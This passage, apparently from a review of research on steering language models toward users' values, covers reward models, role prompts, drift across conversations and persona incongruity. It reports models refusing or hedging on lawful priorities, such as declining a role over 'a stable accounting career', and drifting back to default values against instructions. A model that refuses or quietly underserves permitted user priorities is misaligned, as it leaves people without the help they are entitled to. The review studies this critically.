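During preference training, a reward model scores responses in place of a human rater. If it can't tell which response suits a religious user, training with it can't teach another model to write such a response. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two purpose-built reward models and four general language models in this role. Each model received a user's profile and two responses, and had to choose the response that suited the user.

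The value profiles came from 18 respondents to the World Values Survey, and each profile contained about 200 statements of the person's views. The researchers combined each profile with 16 sets of style preferences, such as brief or detailed, and warm or formal. With 24 conversations in several versions, this produced 165,888 comparisons.

The best model chose correctly 42 per cent of the time without a profile, about 75 per cent with the full profile, and more than 99 per cent with only the relevant statements. The last figure was largely guaranteed, because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given only those statements. The fall to 75 per cent with the full profile still shows that models often fail to use a relevant fact when it appears among many others. This may also be why the full profile did worse than the targeted prompt in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's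 test.

Without a profile, all six models leaned toward secular responses, such as ones that gave God little importance. Yet accuracy was only 1 to 2 per cent higher for secular users than for traditional ones, which suggests that a strong default doesn't always make the opposite value hard to reach. A third of the comparisons differed only in style, which would shrink any measured gap between values, but probably not enough to hide a large one.

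The gap may have been so small because the models only had to recognise a suitable existing response. Writing one is harder, and in earlier experiments with sets of responses, models seldom produced traditional replies unless asked for variety. The gap may therefore arise more when models write responses than when they recognise what a user wants. This comparison is indirect, since Ghate and colleagues didn't test power or achievement.

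They also found that reward models can favor a user's preferred style over the user's values. In some comparisons, one response matched the values and the other matched the style. When the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the models chose style more often, by an average margin of 33 percentage points. Training with such a reward model could produce advice that has the tone a user wants but doesn't reflect their priorities.

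### Does rarity predict resistance?

If "rare" means unpopular among people, rare values are about as easy to reach as common ones. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test, the best scores for the three most popular values (self-direction, benevolence and universalism) and the three least popular (power, tradition and stimulation) differ by 0.01 on Llama and by less on Qwen, after averaging the subdivisions of each value. On Gemini, the unpopular values score 0.02 higher. Power scores poorly, but tradition and stimulation score well enough to offset it.

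Rarity in preference data isn't a much better predictor. Models seldom offer raters traditional responses, yet people who put tradition first had the second-highest score on Llama. The two studies define tradition somewhat differently, but a strong effect of rarity should still have been visible.

A value's low rank in a model's default profile is a better predictor of poor scores, but not a reliable one. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max both rank power and achievement low, and people with those priorities get poor scores. But both models also rank hedonism last or second last, and it is one of the easier values to raise. Both rank security near the top, yet people who put their personal security first still get poor scores. Across the ten basic values, the correlation with the best Llama scores is only 0.18 for GPT-5.2's default ranking and 0.45 for Qwen3-Max's. With ten values, neither correlation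 can be distinguished from chance.

The strongest predictor of a group's best steered score is how well the model's unsteered advice fits its members' whole profiles. Across the 19 groups, the two scores correlate at 0.76 on Llama, 0.61 on Qwen and 0.48 on Gemini. This would explain why hedonism can rank low without being hard to reach, since the fit also depends on the other priorities of people who put it first. The correlations partly reflect the people in the sample, because both scores for each group come from the same eight people and some profiles may be harder to match under any method.

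Conformity shows why the choice of measure matters. It moved less than any other value in Kim and colleagues' test, but people who put conformity first were among the better served on all three of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's models. The default advice already suited them comparatively well, so a value that is hard to steer can still belong to a profile that is easy to reach.

None of these studies counted how often each value appears in the models' training text, so they can't show whether being rare in that text makes a value hard to reach. A fair test would compare values that start equally far from the default but differ in how often people write about them. Achievement and stimulation started at the same score on Llama, but achievement ended 0.14 lower. People often write about success, so if rarity in text caused the difference, achievement would probably have ended higher than stimulation.

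## When does a model adopt a disfavoured value on request, and when does it resist?

Disfavoured values, such as power and hedonism, rank low in a model's default profile. Large models usually adopt such a value when prompted to put it above everything else. They do less well when they have to follow a ranking of several priorities or maintain one priority through a long conversation, and some refuse when asked to reject other people's welfare.

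### When one value overrides everything

The best evidence against a general resistance to disfavoured values comes from two experiments by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues. In the first, they told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose whole outlook and every decision follow from a single supreme principle, which the prompt named and defined. They tested each of the ten basic values in both models, and the named value came first in all 20 cases. It was already first by default in two cases and moved up in the other 18. These included power and hedonism, which ranked in the bottom two places by default in both models. So at least these two models can write from the point of view of someone who cares most about power or pleasure.

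The second experiment gave roles to ten models. In one dilemma, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help would mean losing the record. Each model gave advice three times: without a role, as an athlete focused on records, and as a sportsman who puts compassion before victory. If roles work, achievement should score highest in the record-seeker's advice and lowest in the compassionate sportsman's, with the default advice in between. The scores followed the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Four of the seven exceptions involved universalism, which already scored about as high by default as in the role that supported it, so the role could barely raise it.

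The table averages the published scores over the ten models. Zero is a model's average score across all the dilemmas.

| Value | Default | In a supporting role | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −1.69 | 1.34 | 3.03 |
| Hedonism | −1.41 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Achievement | −0.66 | 1.40 | 2.06 |
| Security | 1.85 | 2.30 | 0.45 |
| Benevolence | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.22 |

Power moved furthest but still ended almost a point below benevolence, and hedonism ended even lower. A test of order can't detect these gaps because it only checks whether each role moved the advice in the right direction.

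The averages also hide large differences between models. In the supporting roles, Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.42 for power, slightly above its best score for benevolence, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored only −0.42. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the order test on all ten values. But in the 12 dilemmas that set power or achievement against benevolence or universalism, the self-interested roles moved its advice toward the values it was supposed to put first without making them dominant. Those values averaged −0.05, and the opposing ones averaged 0.65. The older GPT-5.2 averaged 0.94 and 0.00 in the same roles, so newer models aren't necessarily easier to steer.

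GPT-5.6 Sol did not necessarily serve those roles badly. In some versions of the athlete's dilemma, the rival is having a heart attack, and an adviser can refuse to leave someone to die for a record without failing an ambitious client. In another scenario, a dam causes severe droughts downstream. These dilemmas tie self-interest to serious harm more often than ordinary career questions do, so they may understate how willing the model would be to help someone who simply wants a promotion.

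### What changes in an emergency

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also tested the models under pressure. In the prompt, they wrote that any delay would lead to total failure, ruled out compromise, and demanded an immediate choice between two values. They didn't request either value, so the experiment measures how the default profile changes under pressure.

Security rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.58 points, and hedonism fell in all ten, by an average of 0.47. Tradition and stimulation each fell in nine models. Achievement rose in nine, by an average of 0.39 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.68), although it hardly changed in the two GPT models. Disfavoured values therefore don't all move in the same direction. In a crisis, someone who prizes success might find that a model's answers fit their values better, while someone who prizes pleasure or novelty would probably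 find that they fit worse.

A prompt about imminent disaster naturally suggests security, so the wording could have produced some of the shift. The researchers tested three levels of urgency on Qwen3-Max, and the mildest mentioned no catastrophe. All three produced similar shifts (average correlation 0.84), which makes the wording a less likely explanation, at least for this model. They didn't combine the emergency with an instruction to put a particular value first, so it is unknown whether a steered priority would persist in an emergency.

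### Acting on a value and endorsing it

Just as a defence lawyer can argue a client's case well without agreeing with the client, a model may write advice that serves a person's priority on power even if it gives a lukewarm answer when asked about power itself.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave each model the claim that prioritising a given value is essential for social progress and well-being, and asked it to analyse the claim and discuss the value's main benefits. They then measured each answer's attitude with the valence score, which runs from −2 to +2. The models' answers were slightly negative on average for power (−0.06) and conformity (−0.11), even though they had been asked to discuss benefits.

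Scores that close to zero suggest a balanced verdict more than disapproval. The prompt was a request for an analysis, so a balanced answer was reasonable. The prompt template also named the value without defining it, and "power" and "conformity" sound worse in everyday English than in Schwartz's definitions. "Restraint that avoids upsetting others" might have scored better than "conformity".

The opposite prompt, which invited criticism, separated the values more sharply. Attitudes to stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition turned negative in all ten models. Attitudes to benevolence and security turned negative in half the models, and those to universalism (0.79) and self-direction (0.57) in none. A user who asks what is wrong with ambition will probably get agreement, but the same question about concern for all people will probably get a defence of it.

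Zhang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model can act in line with a value it doesn't genuinely endorse. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, since they measured only what the models wrote. "Endorsement" here means the position an answer takes when someone asks for an assessment, whether or not the model believes it.

For a person asking about a job, it matters more that the model serves their priority than that it praises it. A careers adviser can help an ambitious client without admiring ambition. The model's lack of endorsement becomes a problem only if it affects the advice, for example if the model recommends the better-paid job and then asks whether status is really worth it. The judge scored the attitude of every response, but the researchers report those scores only for the prompts inviting praise or criticism, so it is still unknown whether steered advice carries such reluctance.

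They also compared one model, Qwen2.5-32B, before and after the training that makes it an assistant. Roles shifted its advice in the expected order both times. But after training, its attitude to power under criticism fell from −0.67 to −1.35, and its attitude to universalism rose from 0.15 to 0.58. In this one case, the training seems to have strengthened the model's judgments of values without removing its ability to argue from them.

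### Why a whole profile is harder

These results seem to conflict with the finding that people who prioritise power or achievement get advice that fits them comparatively badly. At least four explanations are possible, and researchers have tested some of them only indirectly.

**Rank correlation is a stricter measure than a test of the top value.** Clara, the user from the earlier example, wants power first, then achievement, security and benevolence. A model that puts power first, followed by benevolence, security and achievement, passes a test of the top value, but its rank correlation with her profile is only 0.2. The stricter measure can't be the whole explanation, though, because even Poole and Jahanbakhsh's best method on Llama often missed the person's top value.

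**The request is more complicated.** A model given a single supreme principle can settle every conflict by it, whereas Clara's profile requires the model to give benevolence a small but real weight. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's targeted prompt worked better than the full profile, which fits this explanation. However, the targeted prompt also identified which values mattered to the question, so it differed from the full profile in more than complexity.

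**The results come from different models.** The supreme-value test used two large commercial models, while the per-value results come mostly from small ones, which tend to be less steerable. But GPT-5.6 Sol's performance in the self-interested roles suggests that a capable model can still resist adopting a disfavoured value.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues scored only the two values in conflict in each dilemma, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the order of all the values relevant to a question. Nobody has tested how much this difference matters.

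A direct test would give one model both kinds of request on the same questions and score the answers both ways. None of these studies ran such a test, which could also be repeated with a smaller model from the same family. The second explanation seems the most promising, because a supreme principle describes almost no real person well. A model that followed such a principle perfectly would give Clara advice that is too extreme, since she ranks benevolence last but hasn't asked anyone to ignore it.

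### Whose values last through a conversation?

Most of these tests score a single reply, but people often discuss a decision over many messages. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second model playing the user. The conversations covered two value conflicts, universalism against power and self-direction against security, with five scenarios for each. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

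They steered the assistant toward one side while the simulated user pushed for the same side or the opposite one. They tried four methods:

- a standing instruction in the prompt
- the same instruction with reminders whenever a judge model detected drift
- activation steering at a fixed strength
- activation steering whose strength depended on how far the model had strayed.

The researchers measured values from a model's activations rather than by scoring the text. They trained a probe, a simple formula that uses those activations to estimate how strongly each value is present. After each turn, they subtracted the estimate for one value from the estimate for its opposite.

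Without steering, all three assistants leaned toward universalism over power and self-direction over security. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistants tended to follow, and a user who favoured power over universalism could even shift the average to the power side. But in 39 of the 48 comparisons where the user and the assistant's instructions pushed in opposite directions, the average ended on the side the model already favoured, regardless of which one supported it.

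Liscio and colleagues conclude that when a model's instructions and its user push toward opposing values, the model's own bias decides which wins. That describes the outcome fairly, but the same outcome can occur without resistance. Suppose an assistant starts 0.5 points toward universalism, its instructions push it 0.4 points toward power, and the user pushes it 0.4 points back. It ends where it started, so universalism "wins", although the model responded equally to both pushes. To show resistance, the researchers would need evidence that equal pushes move the model less in one direction than in the other.

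The results on persistence are more worrying for someone with a disfavoured priority. With only the standing instruction, all three assistants drifted back toward universalism between the first turn and the last, even when the instruction and the user both favoured power. The smaller Llama moved toward power for three or four turns, then reversed and was back on the universalism side by turn seven. A user who prioritises power could therefore get a suitable first answer but much less suitable follow-up advice.

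Reminders reduced this drift in the conflict between universalism and power but made little difference in the other conflict. There was less drift with activation steering, though some conversations ended up as repeated text.

Favoured values faded too, as benevolence did in Kim and colleagues' test of long conversations. When Qwen's instructions favoured self-direction and the user pushed for security, its score fell from 2.10 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. So at least part of the problem is that instructions in general lose influence. The effect on users is still unequal, because the defaults a model drifts back to suit some users better than others.

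These results depend heavily on the probe. Its estimates correlated at about 0.65 with the labels on texts set aside for testing, but nobody compared its estimates for the conversations with human readings. The probe also measures only the difference between two values, so a shift toward universalism could mean that universalism rose, power fell, or both. Real users may also be less single-minded than a model told to push for one value.

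### Refusing, hedging and misunderstanding

A model may fail to express a requested value because it refused, ignored the request or misunderstood it. Kim and colleagues used an automatic classifier to count refusals in their steering experiment. Models refused most often when the prompt asked them to strongly reject a value, and comparatively rarely when it asked them to support one. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-20b refused relatively often, while Grok-4 was among those that refused least. The models differed most on universalism and benevolence.

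Claude and Phi-4 were the two weakly steerable models, but Claude often refused to reject benevolence or universalism, while Phi-4 had one of the lowest refusal rates. Claude's users can therefore see that it won't do what they asked, but Phi-4's users get ordinary-looking advice that doesn't reflect their request.

The wording of the request also affects whether a model adopts the value. In the earlier example about giving up a luxury to donate to charity, Claude declined to play someone who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, because the role "could normalize harmful attitudes toward loved ones". Qwen3-32B accepted the role but misread it. It chose to donate the money, reasoning that the people it cared about would disapprove of selfishness.

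The role required Claude to actively reject the welfare of family and friends. Its refusal looks excessive if we consider only the decision to keep one's own savings, which is lawful, but rejecting others' welfare is much more hostile than giving benevolence a low priority. In Schwartz's questionnaire, a person can rank benevolence last and still care about family and friends, because the profile only records that other things matter more. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Claude would treat someone who puts a career first.

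Limited evidence from real use also suggests that the values Claude resists are not simply the ones it ranks low. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 and found that the models typically supported users' prosocial values and resisted values such as moral nihilism, which is very different from an ordinary goal like wanting a promotion.

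### Which resistance do developers intend?

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, gives users wide control over a model's work and priorities, within the limits that OpenAI and then developers set. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it wants models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

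Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example similar to the job question. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows those assumptions and lets the person correct them. By the same reasoning, if someone has said that success comes first, the model should start its advice from success. Users can also explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it.

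The limits mostly concern harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should respect firm safety boundaries and consider both the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected. In the job example, this gives a model good reason to mention what the sick father would lose, but not to put him first on behalf of a user who has said otherwise.

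Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the previous one and found that the absolute limits were unchanged and that users could still explicitly override the principles OpenAI classes as user-level. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said that the section on staying within bounds was meant to cover every reason it intended for a refusal. By that standard, a refusal for any other reason was a defect.

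Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to judgement. Anthropic says it sets out the intended values at a high level because no document can anticipate every value that might come up, and that it wants Claude to have "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". This flexibility could help Claude distinguish an ambitious user from a cruel one, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a particular refusal was intended. Anthropic lists as an open question how reliably it can steer Claude's expressed values.

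We can't determine what the test results mean from either company's document. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. The models Kim and colleagues tested are older than the update.

The case for wide steerability starts from the fact that people who ask for advice have to live with the result. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) argues that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and found that they largely agreed with its Spec. That is reassuring about the defaults, but much less so for people with rare priorities, since a majority can approve of a default that serves a minority badly, and that minority needs to be able to change it.

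The case for limits is that advice can also affect people who never asked for it. Kim and colleagues warn that someone could use steering to amplify harmful ideologies, and Liscio and colleagues warn that a company could use it to nudge customers without their knowledge. Resistance can also protect people, because a model that keeps defending universalism when a user criticises that value may be harder to talk into harming strangers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe this stability as both good for robustness and a constraint on loyalty.

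These are good reasons to refuse harmful requests and to forbid hidden steering, but much weaker reasons to give an ambitious user advice that suits somebody else. A model can refuse to help sabotage a colleague and still give full weight to the user's career. If a developer wants to limit a lawful priority, it would be better for the model to tell users, because they can't correct for a bias they don't know about.

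Researchers could separate the two kinds of resistance by varying the user's priorities and the requested conduct independently. Suppose two people want the same senior post, one to protect her team and the other to be in charge. Both ask for help preparing for the interview, then for help spreading a false rumour about a rival. A model that helps both with the interview and neither with the rumour is limiting conduct. If it coaches the first person but lectures the second about humility, it is serving a lawful priority badly. None of these studies made that comparison, so it is unknown how much of the measured resistance developers intend.

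## What happens when the requested values form an unusual combination?

Farid campaigns for deep cuts in emissions but opposes phasing out coal because he fears it would destabilize the power grid. Suppose he asks a chatbot to help him write to his local newspaper about a coal plant due to close. His position rests on concern for nature and for the security of society. Neither should be hard for a model to express, since security and universalism, which includes concern for nature, are near the top of models' default profiles.

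The two values are hard to combine because a model learns from text which views tend to go together, and most people who write as climate activists presumably want coal plants closed. Telling the model that Farid is an activist therefore makes arguments for closure more likely, even if the prompt also states his actual view. The values also conflict on this question, since closing the plant would cut emissions and keeping it open would steady the grid.

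A faithful letter could still ask for the plant to stay on standby until storage can cover peak demand, and call for faster cuts in transport and heating in the meantime. A model might instead write a standard plea for closure, or a letter that never takes a position.

### Personas built from survey data

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) measured how much an unexpected combination matters, using models that are now several generations old. Each persona combined a group with a stance on one issue. They compared liberals with conservatives, white with Black Americans, and men with women. For each pair of groups, they used Pew Research Center polls to find the 20 relevant stances on which the two groups differed most, then combined every stance with both groups.

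A persona that combines a group with a stance is congruous if belonging to the group makes someone more likely to hold the stance, and incongruous if it makes them less likely. A liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is congruous, while a liberal who supports higher military spending is incongruous. People with incongruous views are common. In a Pew survey, 44.5 per cent of people who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

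Seven models wrote 105,000 statements from these personas' points of view. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested stance or its opposite, and its labels closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. The table shows the percentage of statements that supported the requested stance, averaged over the models.

| Topic | Stance with no group named | Congruous group | Incongruous group |
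|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable toward incongruous personas than congruous ones. Every column covers the same stances, so the gap can't come from some stances being harder to express. Naming a group expected to hold the stance barely changed the score, but it fell when the group was an unexpected one.

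Part of the drop may come from the task, which was to write a statement the persona would agree with and others would not. For a liberal who supports military spending, a model could do that by writing about another liberal view. GPT-4 would still have had to assign the statement to one side of the military question.

GPT-3.5 was the most steerable model, with almost no gap on race or gender, though its score on politics fell from 100 to 83.5 per cent. It also gave the narrowest portrayals. Liu and colleagues measured how much the statements for each persona differed in meaning, and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.186, compared with 0.353 to 0.535 for the other six models.

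The steerability score checks only stance, so it doesn't penalise this narrowness. A model could score well on an incongruous persona while reflecting only half of it. For example, fifty near-identical letters saying that coal provides reliable electricity would get full marks for Farid, even if none sounded like someone who cares about the climate.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. Eight models took a personality test as 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, and the models that followed the assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them. In every model whose answers correlated above 0.9 with the assigned levels, personas assigned a high level of a trait scored more than six standard deviations above those assigned a low level. Psychologists call a difference of two standard deviations "huge". Some exaggeration is natural when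 a prompt assigns only high, neutral or low, but a difference of six is far outside the human range.

Models may also portray some groups more narrowly than others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models gave less varied self-descriptions when simulating marginalised gender and ethnic groups.

### A method for people who defy their group

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) built a system for this problem called QuirkyMind. Their paper, *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, calls an answer incongruous if it is a person's true view but few people with the same background would give it. Their example is a climate activist who, like Farid, opposes phasing out coal for the sake of the grid.

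QuirkyMind represents a persona in two parts. The first is the exact wording of the person's background and the question, which the model needs to write a suitable reply. A separate encoder produces the second, a summary of their overall meaning that changes little if the wording changes. The system converts this summary into 32 extra vectors and feeds them to the model alongside the words.

Training alternates between two goals over a simulated conversation. The first moves the model's internal state toward the answer the person gave and away from the other options, and the second makes the model more likely to write that answer. The main model stays frozen, and a small adapter learns the final task.

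The researchers tested QuirkyMind on Pew respondents, with 12 questions on each of seven topics and 200 to 400 people per topic. They held out a fifth of the people for testing. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B chose a respondent's real answer.

| Topic | Plain prompt (%) | QuirkyMind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 25.8 | 33.9 |
| Science | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Religion | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Politics | 13.8 | 48.4 |
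| Methodology | 27.4 | 49.1 |
| Journalism | 24.5 | 40.0 |
| Global | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| Average | 28.8 | 40.7 |

The average rose by 12 points, about 5 of which came from politics. The politics results were also unstable. After the same training, Qwen averaged 30.8 per cent on politics, with a spread of 23 points between runs. Before training, all three models in the test scored exactly 13.8 per cent on politics, probably because they were giving everyone much the same answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from switching to a more popular answer rather than from understanding the individual better. Llama didn't improve on religion.

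The comparison with plain prompting is also uneven. The plain prompt gave the person's ideology, income and economic situation, but not their unusual view. No model could work out from "liberal, high income" that this liberal disagrees with most others. QuirkyMind also used the person's answers to other questions and learned from other respondents, so the test doesn't show how much the two-part representation contributed. A fairer test would include the person's other answers in the plain prompt.

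A simple lookup table might do about as well as Llama. Chu and colleagues classify 61 per cent of their 9,106 cases as incongruous because the person's view differs from the most common one in their group. If that classification applies to single answers, always choosing the group's most common answer would be right in the other 39 per cent of cases, close to Llama's 40.7. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four other models with a table of the most common answers among people with the same demographics. The models at best matched the table on an American survey, and were 11 to 22 points less accurate on a survey of 63 countries.

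A separate breakdown shows little sign that QuirkyMind especially helps unusual people. With plain prompting, accuracy was at most 1.7 points lower for incongruous cases than for congruous ones. Training then helped the congruous cases slightly more in all three models. Llama rose from 28.6 to 35.4 per cent on congruous cases and from 28.4 to 33.9 on incongruous ones. Its overall score is 40.7, but an average of the two final figures cannot be higher than both, so the figures must come from different runs or contain an error.

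Chu and colleagues also examined about 400 errors. In an eighth of them, the model had turned a persona with conflicting views into a consistent one. The researchers suspect that their own training method contributes to this, because it rewards consistency and may penalise real contradictions.

### Asking for several values at once

Those experiments combined group labels with opinions, whereas Kim and colleagues asked models to support or reject two values at once, each strongly or slightly.

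Asking for compatible values had roughly additive effects. When the prompt asked for benevolence and universalism, or for self-direction and stimulation, both values rose in the output, and asking for one more strongly than the other shifted the output in about that proportion. Asking for power and security together raised face, the value between them on the Schwartz circle, as much as asking for face directly did.

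When a prompt combined opposed values, their effects were not additive, and models tended to favour one value at the expense of the other. This was clearest when the prompt asked them to strongly reject both. One value fell sharply while the other fell less or even rose slightly. For example, models favoured conformity over hedonism. However, conformity barely falls even when it is the only value a prompt rejects, so this result may reflect how models treat conformity more than how they combine values.

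Kim and colleagues then gave models five targets at once: one value to support strongly, two to support slightly, one to reject slightly and one to reject strongly. The value with the strongest positive target largely determined the result. Negative targets mostly weakened support for a value without turning the response against it. For example, when models were told to strongly support universalism and strongly reject benevolence, their responses moved toward neutral on benevolence. Support for conformity could even fall when models were told to support it slightly, if universalism had the strongest positive target.

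Someone who cares deeply about humanity but little about their relatives would therefore probably get advice that reflects the first priority better than the second. These results also fit the earlier finding that naming a few relevant values works better than supplying a full profile, since a longer list contains more values that the strongest one can override.

### Stereotypes or a real conflict?

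Liu and colleagues suspect that models overgeneralise from the group label. Most liberals oppose higher military spending, so a model asked to write as a liberal tends to express that view even when told to take the opposite one. Their results support this explanation quite well, since the models could express the stances without a label, and a liberal could write one sentence in favour of military spending.

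Chen and colleagues provide further evidence that models rely too heavily on labels. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks. In the models' answers, it explained up to 67 per cent, and larger models were no better. Xiao and colleagues report a more direct case, in which a model refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant because these traits might not suit "a stable accounting career". The model also raised a more reasonable objection, that the accountant had no education.

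But labels sometimes have little influence. In Xiao and colleagues' test of moral judgments, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. Stereotyping seems to depend heavily on the question and the prompt, so it can't explain every failure.

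It may also be hard to predict which combinations a model will treat as odd. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people's stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups, while models' stereotypes can have little basis in what those groups actually think. A model might therefore have trouble with a combination that is common in surveys but not with a rare one.

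The alternative explanation is that the request can't be met. This is more plausible for Kim and colleagues' opposed pairs, because some of their questions were moral dilemmas, where an action that serves one value often harms the other. Whether two values conflict depends on the question. Advice to run for environment minister could suit someone who prizes both power and universalism, but that person would have to choose between the two values when deciding whether to build a dam that would ruin the neighbours' rivers.

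Models can also fail to combine two priorities that a person could reconcile. *PersonaManifold* (2026) describes a model steered halfway between a conflict-averse paediatrician and a combative trial lawyer. Asked how it would respond to public criticism from a colleague, the model said it would "both appreciate and challenge the criticism". A person with both tendencies might calmly defend the work and offer to discuss the details later. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) similarly found that when a person's sex and education suggested different opinions, models failed to weigh the two and work out what that person would probably think.

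Stereotyping therefore better explains Liu and colleagues' results, and real conflict probably explains some of Kim and colleagues' results. QuirkyMind's results don't support either explanation over the other, because the plain prompt left out the unusual view.

### How to tell them apart

Farid's letter can't settle the matter, because his combination is unusual and his values also conflict on the question of coal. A test would need to vary the two separately:

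| | Values agree on the question | Values conflict on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Common combination | A climate activist who wants a coal plant closed | A parent who wants both a promotion and more time at home |
| Unusual combination | A climate activist who supports nuclear power because of its low emissions | Farid |

If stereotypes are the problem, fidelity should be low for both unusual combinations, Farid's and the nuclear power supporter's. If conflict between the values is the problem, fidelity should be low for Farid and the parent, even though many parents want both things.

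Researchers would also need to know whether a good answer exists, and they could again use answers written by people who hold each combination as the benchmark. If Farid's own letter scores well on both values and the model's doesn't, the request was possible. An easier check would be to have the model generate a hundred letters. A single good one would prove that the model can write it, but if all hundred were bad, someone else might still be able to write a good one.

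The type of mistake would also help identify its cause. A model that relies on stereotypes should tend to argue for closing the plant, whereas one that has trouble with a real conflict between values should hedge or switch sides between attempts. Removing the word "activist" while keeping Farid's priorities should help in the first case but not in the second. Researchers could also adapt Chen and colleagues' measure by having a model write letters for many activists and non-activists, with each person's view on coal stated in the prompt. Among people with the same stated view, the activist label should explain almost none of the variation in whether the letters support closure.

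If no answer can serve both values, a low fidelity score isn't caused by a flaw in the model, and stronger steering won't help. The most useful reply would then be an explanation of where the two priorities conflict, with a question about which matters more to the user.

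## How does training make rare priorities hard to reach?

Researchers have found several ways training could make some priorities harder to reach, but nobody has traced the steerability gap to a particular stage of training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh link the gap to models' prosocial defaults, but they compared finished models, so their results don't show where those defaults come from or whether they cause the gap.

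Other researchers have changed one part of training at a time, such as the starting model or the fine-tuning data. But they measured opinions or reward scores rather than how well a model's advice fits someone's values. Their results suggest that a leaning that a model picks up early in training tends to persist through the later stages. In this section, a "rare" response is one the model seldom gives by default, unless stated otherwise.

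### Pretraining

Developers usually build the reward model for preference training from an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then train the resulting model on raters' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores still reflect the original language model.

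Researchers asked ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The researchers then compared the ranks of two groups of words from psychology: agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

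The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

Both families still favoured relationships over personal goals. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based ones. This may be why ambitious users got some of the worst-fitting advice from Llama in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test, despite Llama's relative lean toward agency. Agency also matches Schwartz's achievement and power values only loosely, because it includes words such as "freedom", which is closer to self-direction.

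Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model assigned to these words. The difference was already present in the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

They then built their own reward models from the two small models, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the reward models was widest at the start and narrowed during training on 77,000 comparisons, but it levelled off about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap between it and the other two.

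Christian and colleagues changed only the starting model, so their result is good evidence that reward models inherit a lean from it. The evidence that this lean comes from pretraining is slightly weaker, because both starting models had already been through instruction tuning (the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant). Pretraining is still the likely source, because the pretrained versions show a matching pattern. But Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, and nobody counted how often agency and communion words appear in their training text, so the experiment doesn't show that rarity in text caused the lean. It also relied on one-word answers, which can't show whether the lean affects a chatbot's advice.

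### Supervised fine-tuning

During supervised fine-tuning, a model seems to pick up the positions in its sample answers very quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four pretrained Llama and Qwen models on one of two public datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and GPT-3.5) or Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers).

At intervals during training, each model was asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The answers are opinions, not basic values, and Schwartz warns that people can hold the same opinion for different reasons.

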